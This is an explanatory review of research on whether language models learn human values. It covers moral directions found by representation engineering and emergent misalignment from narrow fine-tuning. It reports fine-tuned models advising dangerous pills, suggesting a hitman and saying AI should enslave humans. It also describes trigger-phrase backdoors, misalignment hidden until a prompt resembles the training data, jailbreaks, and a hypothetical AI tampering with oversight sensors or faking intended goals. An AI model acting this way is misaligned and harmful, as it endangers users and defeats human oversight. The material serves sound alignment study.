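# Moral representations and emergent misalignment as evidence about what values language models learn

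## Whether a model can learn values as well as it learns faces

Large language models learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. That writing is full of praise, blame, advice and argument about how to live, so a model that predicts it well has probably learned something about human values. How much it has learned, and in what form, matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and would endorse. Researchers have found patterns inside models that track honesty and morality. They have also found that training a model further on one narrow bad task can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Some people take these results as signs that a model learns a coherent concept of human values, much as an image model learns faces.

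The comparison with faces goes back to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts (Grace, 2022). The essay lists gaps in the standard argument that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Grace doubted one step of that argument, the claim that an AI whose goals differ even slightly from human values would produce an almost worthless future.

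### Fragile value and missing noses

The step rests on a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that value is fragile. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, a reference page from the forum where much of this debate took place, gives the usual definitions. Human values are complex if no short set of rules can sum them up. They are fragile if losing even a small part of the rules could lead to results that most people would reject. Phone numbers are fragile in a similar way, since a caller who gets one digit wrong does not reach someone similar to the intended friend.

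Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another example is a mind that values the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether anything was discovered. Yudkowsky held that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but he did not claim this of every value.

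Grace answered that these examples show what happens when a whole component of value drops to zero, and that they are little evidence about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet image models that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected portraits from a website of machine-generated faces and reported that almost none on the site looked malformed, though one had come out as neon green goo. On this view, a person who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake as a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. Writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now that systems learn from examples.

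Grace's broader argument is that the values a system learns need not exactly match the ones its trainers intended. People's values differ too, and most people don't regard a future shaped by other people's values as a catastrophe. If people also learn their values largely from examples, the differences among them give a rough idea of the errors to expect from machine learning, and more data should shrink those errors. Grace allowed for one large exception, in which training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. That system's values could differ from the intended ones by almost any amount.

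### The replies

Two months later, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein wrote one of the fullest responses, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They agreed that some small differences are harmless. One such case is when the learned estimate U′(s) never differs from the true worth U(s) of an outcome s by more than a small amount ε. An AI that picks the outcome with the highest estimate then loses at most 2ε of true worth, because the estimate can overrate the chosen outcome by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

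A learned estimate of how good plans are could be right about 999,999 plans in a million and wildly overrate the last one. A search for the top-scoring plan would then return that one mistake. The mistake Jenner and Treutlein had in mind was an AI tampering with the sensors through which people watch it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. An estimate trained on human approval might score that outcome very highly.

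Image models show the same weakness. Many face generators of the time learned by competing against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated faces from photographs. The generators' samples look human, but searching for the image that the discriminator scores as most face-like generally produces something that isn't a face. Critics thought this search was the fairer comparison, since a very capable AI would look for outcomes better than any in its training data.

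Grace's defenders answered that nobody uses a face model that way. They also said the critics had changed the subject. Grace had claimed that a learned model of a complicated thing need not leave out anything important, and image models support that claim. Whether a recogniser can withstand a determined search for its errors is a separate question. Some added that an agent with good values wouldn't go looking for its own blind spots, just as a person who wants a happy marriage doesn't seek out whatever would most strongly trigger the thought "happy marriage". Rare errors are dangerous if a system searches widely for whatever scores highest on its concept of value, but less so if the concept mostly shapes which plans it considers in the first place.

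Another objection was that people recognise faces almost perfectly, and so can catch nearly every mistake an image model makes, but are much worse at telling whether a plan or a whole future is good. A system that learns from their verdicts may therefore learn what looks good to people rather than what is good, and testing would not reveal the difference. One disastrous decision in a million might also do great harm, whereas one hideous portrait in a million does none. The unreliability of human judges seems the most damaging objection to the analogy, because more data of the same kind would come from the same judges and so would not help.

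The most common objection was that a capable AI will understand human values, as it will understand chemistry, but may not care about them. Several critics said this had been the worry all along. Defenders pointed to Yudkowsky's own writing of 2008, which described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" that no training data could fully mark out. If ordinary training can communicate those boundaries, part of the old problem is solved. The critics replied that an accurate concept of goodness helps only if the system acquires it while people can still shape what the system aims at, and they expected that to happen too late.

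### The optimistic case in 2026

Language models have since made the first half of Grace's claim look much stronger. In Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that a system trained on human text "understands human values fairly innately now". According to the article, the leading systems of the late 2010s learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it was unclear how anyone would teach them values. A language model is trained on text that uses the word "happiness" in countless contexts before anyone trains it to be helpful, and it can then follow instructions that mention happiness without a formal definition. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from the same year, likewise argues that some older worries do not apply to language models, though it estimates that only 10% to 20% of the work of alignment is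 done.

Transformer also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training on text. This goes well beyond what Garriga-Alonso said, because having motivations is different from understanding values. Humanlike motivations also include spite and greed. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave the article another reason for caution, which is a version of the old point about extreme cases. He said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

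So the analogy with faces runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does the model have a value concept, meaning an internal representation that sorts actions or outcomes into better and worse across many topics?
- Is that concept accurate?
- Does it drive what the model does?

The example of a face with a missing nose bears on whether a model has a concept of values without obvious gaps. The arguments about extreme cases and fallible judges concern how accurate that concept is, and the worry that an AI will know what people value and not care concerns how it will behave. To get evidence on any of these questions, researchers have to look inside models as well as read their answers.

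### How researchers look inside a model

A language model is first pretrained on a vast body of text. At each point in the text, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts a little better. The result is a base model, which can continue any kind of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through a form of fine-tuning called assistant training. They train it on example conversations and then on ratings of its answers by people or other models.

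A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. A direction is a list of the same length and can be pictured as an arrow through the space of possible activations. How far an activation extends along that arrow can track a concept such as honesty.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have found a direction for honesty, **h** = (1, 2, −2). They give the model two sentences and record the activation at the last token of each. They score each activation by taking its dot product with **h**, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

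| Sentence | Activation | Dot product with **h** |
|---|---|---|
| "She handed in the wallet she found." | (2, 3, 1) | 2 + 6 − 2 = 6 |
| "She hid the wallet and denied it." | (3, 0, 2) | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 |

The honest act scores higher. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is running. Adding **h** to the activation of the second sentence gives (3 + 1, 0 + 2, 2 − 2) = (4, 2, 0), which scores 4 + 4 − 0 = 8. The rise from −1 to 8 is guaranteed by arithmetic, since adding **h** to any activation raises its score by 9, the dot product of **h** with itself. The experiment tests how this change affects the model's output. The later layers work from the altered numbers, and the researchers check whether the model now continues the story differently, perhaps with a confession.

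Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The length of **h** is the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3. The direction (2, 2, −1) also has length 3, and its dot product with **h** is 8, so their similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. The dot product of (2, 1, 2) with **h** is 0, so their similarity is also 0.

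Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of features, each with its own direction, using only a few at a time. The features have no labels, so people read the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents. The guess can be wrong or too narrow, and one way to check it is to steer the model with the feature.

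### What would count as evidence

The telling test of whether a model has a value concept is whether it transfers to new subjects. Researchers might find a direction in the model's activations using sentences about theft, then check whether it also separates good from bad in sentences about medicine, broken promises or cruelty to animals. If it fails on those subjects, it represents something specific to theft. If it succeeds, it may still be tracking pleasant words, which descriptions of good acts tend to contain. Good test sets therefore include cases where the tone doesn't match the conduct, such as a charming swindler or a surgeon who causes pain while treating a patient.

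Measuring the accuracy of a model's concept of values requires comparing it with human judgment. Agreement on easy cases is weak evidence, because even a crude concept would pass. Rare and unfamiliar cases are more informative, as is searching for the text that scores highest, the counterpart of asking for the most face-like image. If that search turns up flattery or nonsense, the concept has the flaw that Jenner and Treutlein described. But the comparison is only as good as the human judgments, and there is no established correct answer for some questions, such as whether a proposal to reorganise a society is good.

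A high score doesn't show that the concept drives behaviour, because a model may carry information that it never uses to produce its output. To test for a causal role, researchers have to steer the model along the direction or remove it, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as well as its vocabulary. Fine-tuning is another intervention. If training on one bad habit changes behaviour in unrelated areas, something shared probably connects them, though it need not be a concept of value.

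Even a moral concept that affects a model's behaviour may not make that behaviour good. To write a convincing villain, a model has to use what it has learned about right and wrong to pick what the villain would do. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, show the same thing in ordinary assistants. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so whatever the model has learned about values is still there, yet a few lines of text can make it act against those values.

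## Directions for honesty and morality inside language models

Researchers began looking for a moral direction before chatbots were common. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) scored right and wrong conduct using sentence embeddings from BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) then reduced the score to a single direction.

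The researchers put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the first principal component of the embeddings, which is the direction along which they vary most. This direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation. They scaled the scores from −1 to 1 and compared them with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 234 online participants. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

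The direction's scores depended on more than the verb. "Killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" scored −1. In 966 pairs of similar sentences, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person, it scored the better act higher 84% of the time. But it gave eating meat −0.6, although most online participants approved of it, and having a gun for self-defence −0.7, although participants were evenly split on it. When the researchers started from randomly chosen verbs, the correlation weakened or vanished, so it depended partly on their choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues said the scores reflect the norms of whoever wrote the training text and don't show what is right.

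They also used BERT's score to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. For prompts that already leaned toxic, the chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic fell from 71% to 31%. The score is useful as a filter, but this result doesn't show that either model uses such a direction when it predicts words.

### Building a reading vector

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, developed a general method for finding directions in models that generate text. It has five steps:

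1. The researchers put each example into a template that names the concept. For truthfulness, the model reads a question and an answer, followed by the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. They record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to predict a verdict.
3. They group the examples into pairs, subtract one activation from the other and scale each difference **d**ᵢ to length 1.
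4. They compute the first principal component of these differences. This is essentially the direction **v** of length 1 that makes the sum of the squared dot products, Σ(**v** · **d**ᵢ)², as large as possible. They call it the reading vector.
5. They score new text by taking the dot product of its activation with **v**.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two examples share, including the template. If the examples differ mainly in truthfulness, most of what remains should concern truthfulness. Because step 4 squares the dot products, the order within a pair doesn't matter, so the researchers don't need to know which answer is true. They do need some labels afterwards to decide whether **v** or −**v** points toward "true", because both fit equally well. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough, though an unlucky small sample can produce a direction for some superficial feature instead.

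When Zou and colleagues left the template out of one experiment, accuracy dropped sharply. The direction therefore depends partly on how the model responds when asked about the concept by name. This is a weaker finding than showing that the model applies the concept unprompted.

To study a behaviour such as lying, they changed the template. They told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and recorded activations throughout its reply.

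### Four tests of a direction

Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment, which give different evidence about whether a model has a concept, whether the concept is accurate and whether it drives behaviour.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Check whether the scores predict labels on new examples | The model has the concept, and it is accurate as far as the labels are |
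| Manipulation | Add or subtract the direction and watch the output | Something along the direction drives behaviour |
| Termination | Remove the direction and measure what gets worse | The behaviour depends on the direction |
| Recovery | Remove the concept entirely, then restore only the direction | The direction is enough to produce the behaviour |

Termination experiments replace an activation **a** with **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**, whose dot product with the direction **v** is zero, so the later layers get no information along that direction. Only correlation experiments test accuracy, and a model that had learned the labellers' mistakes would still pass them. Zou and colleagues ran mostly correlation and manipulation experiments.

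### Honesty

The honesty direction predicted, with over 90% accuracy on new examples, whether the researchers had told the model to be honest or dishonest. This is modest evidence by itself, since the direction might only reflect the instruction, so the researchers also tested it on stories that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade of D−. The dishonesty score rose when the model falsely reported a B+. It also rose on passages where the model only discussed the possible consequences of a lie. These were selected examples, and the researchers left a full evaluation of the lie detector to later work.

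One manipulation test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard test, the model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, chose correctly 35.9% of the time. Steering raised this to 54.0%, whereas telling the model to be truthful had not helped.

Most of that gain came from a vector that changes with every question. Adding the reading vector, which is one fixed honesty direction, raised accuracy only to 42.4%. To reach 54.0%, the researchers ran each question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, then added the difference between the two sets of activations. This contrast vector can carry information about the particular answer as well as a general push towards honesty.

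Zou and colleagues concluded that the model often had the right answer and was being dishonest. An unsteered model did have much of the information, since it scored 50.3% when the researchers asked it to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words. But "dishonest" may be too strong, because the standard test measures which answer is the most likely text, and a popular misconception can be likely without any intention to deceive.

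### Utility: a direction that reads but does not steer

The experiments on utility, or how good a situation is for the person in it, show most clearly why reading a concept isn't enough. Zou and colleagues took pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. They used several methods to find directions and gave each direction three tests.

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier on labelled examples, produced the direction that picked the better scenario most often, but adding or subtracting this direction barely changed what the model wrote. One likely reason is that a classifier can use any entry of the activation that improves its accuracy, even one unrelated to the concept. For example, if one entry contains the concept plus noise and another contains only the same noise, the classifier can subtract the second from the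 first to measure the concept more accurately. Adding the resulting direction to the activation then also changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept.

Another direction, the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", worked well for both classifying scenarios and steering the model. Removing it did not noticeably hurt the model's ability to tell the scenarios apart, so the model must have had other ways to do so. The best direction overall came from a simpler calculation, the average activation for good scenarios minus the average for bad ones.

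Even the successful steering supports a narrower conclusion than the word "utility" suggests. The researchers used a template about "happiness". To judge the steering, they cut 250 scenarios off midway, had the model continue them and used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive. This shows that the direction can make a story more cheerful, but a cheerful story may still contain bad conduct.

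### Morality in games

The morality direction scored 85.0% on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday right and wrong. The labels are the judgments of the people who made the dataset, mostly on short, fairly clear cases. The score is good evidence that the model has some moral concept, but little evidence about how accurate that concept is on the hard cases that worried Grace's critics.

Zou and colleagues tested behaviour with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that counts a player's immoral acts and its pursuit of power. They fine-tuned a small set of extra weights to shift the model's activations as a contrast vector would, rather than adding the morality direction while the model played. The contrast vector came from asking the model to play either a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. The immorality scores below are averages over 30 games,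 and higher scores are worse.

| Model | Steered towards immorality | Not steered | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 110.0 | 100.2 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 97.6 | 96.6 | 92.4 |

All four changes go the expected way, but they are small. In the smaller model, immorality rose by about 10% when the activations were shifted one way and fell by 7% when they were shifted the other way. In the larger model, it rose by 1% and fell by 4%. The researchers gave no error bars, so the 1% rise may be due to chance. Their instruction combined immorality with power-seeking, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. They also gave no comparison with a model that simply received the role-play instruction. The experiment supports the claim that shifting these activations can slightly change a model's behavior, but it falls well short of showing that a moral concept governs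 that behavior.

A detector for immorality correctly responded when a model considered threatening children with a firearm, but it also responded when the words "use the gun" appeared in harmless text. Zou and colleagues suggested that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and doubted that the detector reliably tracks intent. BERT's low score for owning a gun in self-defence looks like the same weakness. A direction that tracks the usual associations of words can still do well on most test questions.

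### One direction or several

Early work looked for a single direction from wrong to right inside models. By 2026 researchers were asking whether models distinguish between kinds of moral concern. Two studies that year took their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and the assistant-trained version of each. For each of the five foundations, they averaged the activations for about 200 short descriptions of violations, then subtracted the average for a comparison set, such as breaches of mere convention. They used the resulting direction to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled, with a higher score meaning more of that foundation.

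All five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts in all seven base models, so assistant training did not create them. It did change them, strengthening care in one Llama model and weakening all five foundations in one Qwen model. The separation was modest, even at whichever layer separated the posts best. In the median model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty does so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

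Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how such directions relate to one another. The study trained six classifiers on OLMo, a family of open models, each to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences with matching length and topic. It considered three possible arrangements:

- **Collapse:** all six directions are nearly the same, so the model registers that a text is about morality and little else.
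- **Isolation:** the directions are unrelated, with cosine similarities near 0.
- **Integration:** the directions are distinct but related, in ways that reflect known links between moral concerns.

Reblitz-Richardson counted how many dimensions capture 90% of the variation among the six directions, and found five at every layer. Collapsed directions should need only one or two, so Reblitz-Richardson treats five as evidence against collapse. It can't be evidence for integration over isolation, because six random directions also give five. Five is the highest possible result because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions. The six remainders then add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other five.

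Even the case against collapse needs support from another measure, because subtracting the average removes what collapsed directions would have in common, and the small random differences left could still fill five dimensions. The cosine similarities between the directions are better evidence. They averaged about 0.26, far below the 1 that collapse implies and clearly above the 0 expected under isolation. The similarities between six directions for unrelated matters such as tense, topic and sentiment, built in the same way, averaged 0.013.

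This suggests that the moral directions share something, but it may not be morality. Descriptions of cruelty and betrayal are also emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether several kinds of non-moral emotional text would share a direction too. The full definition of integration also requires links that match moral psychology. The theory predicts that care and fairness will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Neither study found this grouping, though Reblitz-Richardson had too few categories for a conclusive test. The studies also disagree about which categories are most closely related. In OLMo, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, whereas Yu and colleagues found that both stood apart and that loyalty and authority nearly merged.

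The method of finding directions may explain some of this. When Reblitz-Richardson tried principal components of paired differences, as in the 2023 work, the directions classified poorly. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the small sample of 32 pairs, but Zou and colleagues often succeeded with fewer. Zou and colleagues also asked the model about the concept by name, which Reblitz-Richardson did not.

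Neither 2026 study directly tests for a value concept. The classifiers in one study separate moral subject matter from neutral text, and the directions in the other mostly separate one kind of wrong from another. A model could make both distinctions without ranking kindness above cruelty. The older experiments on ETHICS come closer to testing for that ranking.

Evidence that models use these directions is also limited. Reblitz-Richardson reports steering results without a random direction for comparison, and calls them preliminary. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to a model's activations and measured its answers to a moral questionnaire. The answers shifted steadily with the strength of steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering had not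 simply broken the models. But their measure of the answers was the probability of each rating on a five-point scale. They did not test whether a model steered towards care would treat people better, or whether steering changed which harmful requests it refused.

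## What narrow fine-tuning changes in behaviour and inside the model

Researchers found emergent misalignment in experiments with fine-tuning rather than steering. Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and colleagues announced the effect in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*.

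Their training set paired 6,000 requests for help with Python code with answers that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4o's misalignment rate, the share of answers judged harmful or hostile to human interests, rose from 0% before fine-tuning to about 20% after. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, reached about 50%, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

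In one answer, a fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might cause wooziness. In another, a model suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. In other answers, models said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers surveyed about the experiment had not expected this result. The fine-tuned models also did markedly worse than control models on two tests that Zou and colleagues had used, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and MACHIAVELLI for conduct in games.

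### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can change a model in many ways, so Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models trained on other data.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code for the same requests | Almost no misaligned answers | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a security class | Almost no misaligned answers | The flawed code has this effect whatever the request |
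| Examples of obeying harmful requests (a jailbroken model) | No comparable broad misalignment | The model has only stopped refusing |
| Insecure code tied to a trigger phrase | Misaligned answers only when the phrase appears | Fine-tuning damages the model's behaviour everywhere |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, mostly when the question imitates the training format | The effect requires code |

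The number sequences contained no advice or opinions, but they included many numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o wrote them under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", which the researchers deleted before training. Training on sequences that GPT-4o wrote without the instruction produced almost no misalignment.

Betley and colleagues drew their main hypothesis from the security-class control, which keeps the original dataset's answers and changes only the request. They concluded that the effect of the training depends on the intent the answer seems to reveal. Slipping a flaw into someone's program looks malicious, but the same code doesn't when a teacher has asked for it.

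Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same security-class data. When they reworded the test questions to mention preparing materials for a class, as the training data did, the misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the security-class data reached only 0.3%. An innocent request in the training data therefore prevents most of the effect, but in at least one model it also hides some of it.

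### The lost-filter reading

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, offers a simpler explanation in its title. The post describes repeating the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, which produced a model that seemed more odd than evil. The model said that as ruler of the world it would make kindness mandatory and build "empathy centers". It answered a Muslim user with "As a Muslim, I", as if it were continuing the user's text, and sometimes it produced nothing.

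The team proposed that fine-tuning had broken the restraints OpenAI added after pretraining, so the model went back to predicting what people write online, some of which is hostile. If so, its answers should sound more human. To test this, the team posed as devout believers in various religions and asked the original and fine-tuned GPT-4o what they thought of God. They also asked what excited the models most when drunk. They collected 100 responses from each model and had an unmodified GPT-4o estimate the probability that a human had written each one. It rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more likely to be human. The difference was significant for every religion except Jedi, which was included as a control.

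One of the original researchers replied that the test had left out the most important comparison, with the secure-code and security-class models. Models fine-tuned on secure code become less coherent too, but not misaligned, and they might sound just as human. Without that comparison, the test couldn't show that a human-sounding style has anything to do with misalignment. The replication team agreed that the comparison was worth making. They had already conceded that they couldn't explain the number sequences, or why asking for answers in a code format makes misalignment worse.

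Other evidence counts more strongly against the lost-filter reading. The insecure-code models usually still refuse openly harmful requests, which is hard to reconcile with a missing filter. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had no assistant training to lose. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. The base model trained on insecure code then often gave misaligned answers, at a higher rate than its assistant-trained counterpart, while the base model trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain, because a script that displays "join my cult" can count both as bad code and as a misaligned answer.

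### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

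The researchers also got the effect through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards incorrect ones. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

Narrow fine-tuning also causes broad misalignment in models without safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. In the reinforcement learning experiments on the smaller model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

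To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers compared its features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining data. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
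3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 high-ranking features, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the passages on which each of the ten was most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their comparison.

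Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features increased factual errors. So even in this study, different kinds of misaligned behaviour can increase separately. The labels also describe ways of speaking, and a feature that helps a model write a villain's lines need not be a value concept.

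OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives the lost-filter reading some support. It examined features that became less active after fine-tuning. Strengthening some of them re-aligned the model, so they seem to protect it, but many of the features did little to steer a model towards misalignment. Losing protection is probably part of what happens, while the persona features push the model towards misalignment.

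### Re-alignment and what it leaves behind

Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. When they trained the GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on insecure code on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

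Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misalignment that had been trained away would return when a prompt resembled the original training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they also told it to write its answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. GPT-4o without either round of fine-tuning gives no misaligned answers. Some misalignment therefore remained, but the harmless conversations had removed most of it.

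Mixing good and bad data hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set and harmless chat the rest, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% with the Python instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

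Misalignment may be detectable in a model's features before it appears in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature's activation rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the models' misalignment score was still 0%. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data with 5% insecure code misbehaved if the prompt asked for a Python string.

These results partly support the idea that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts, since similarity to the training prompts clearly affects how often it happens. But similarity doesn't explain the content of the answers, because nothing in a set of fish recipes resembles the other harmful things the model says.

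### Testing the character explanation

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the most developed account of that content. A base model has to predict the words of all sorts of people and fictional characters. On this account, assistant training then narrows that range to one sort of character, the Assistant. In the formal version, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, making characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less so.

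Suppose there are only two possible characters, a helpful one with a probability of 99% and a malicious one with a probability of 1%. The helpful one slips a flaw into a user's code 5% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 50% after two examples and about 91% after three. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, and the odds don't change. This would explain why the security-class data did so much less harm. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning works just like updating on evidence, and they don't know how complete their account is.

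The account predicts that the bad characters are already in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models. In Google's Gemma 3, steering with one feature gave a misalignment rate of 62% without any harmful fine-tuning, whereas harmful fine-tuning reached at most 35%. The feature was most active on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect, so steering alone doesn't explain it. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as promising had this effect.

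The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated the working features. The pages came from a public collection, since the companies don't publish their own training data. The search repeatedly found sarcastic opinion pieces and stories about villains, domination and manipulation. This suggests where the features might come from, but it doesn't show that a model learned them from such pages.

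Training on the pages themselves didn't produce coherent misalignment, even after Vetter and colleagues cleaned them up and paired them with suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on the results raised Gemma 3's rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random pages. Both the villainous content and its form therefore matter. The persona selection model would predict an effect of form, because an answer in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain is. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

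If the Assistant has become a worse character, it might also describe itself as one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated their own misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, at an average of 0.04 before harmful fine-tuning, 0.53 after it, and 0.19 after re-alignment.

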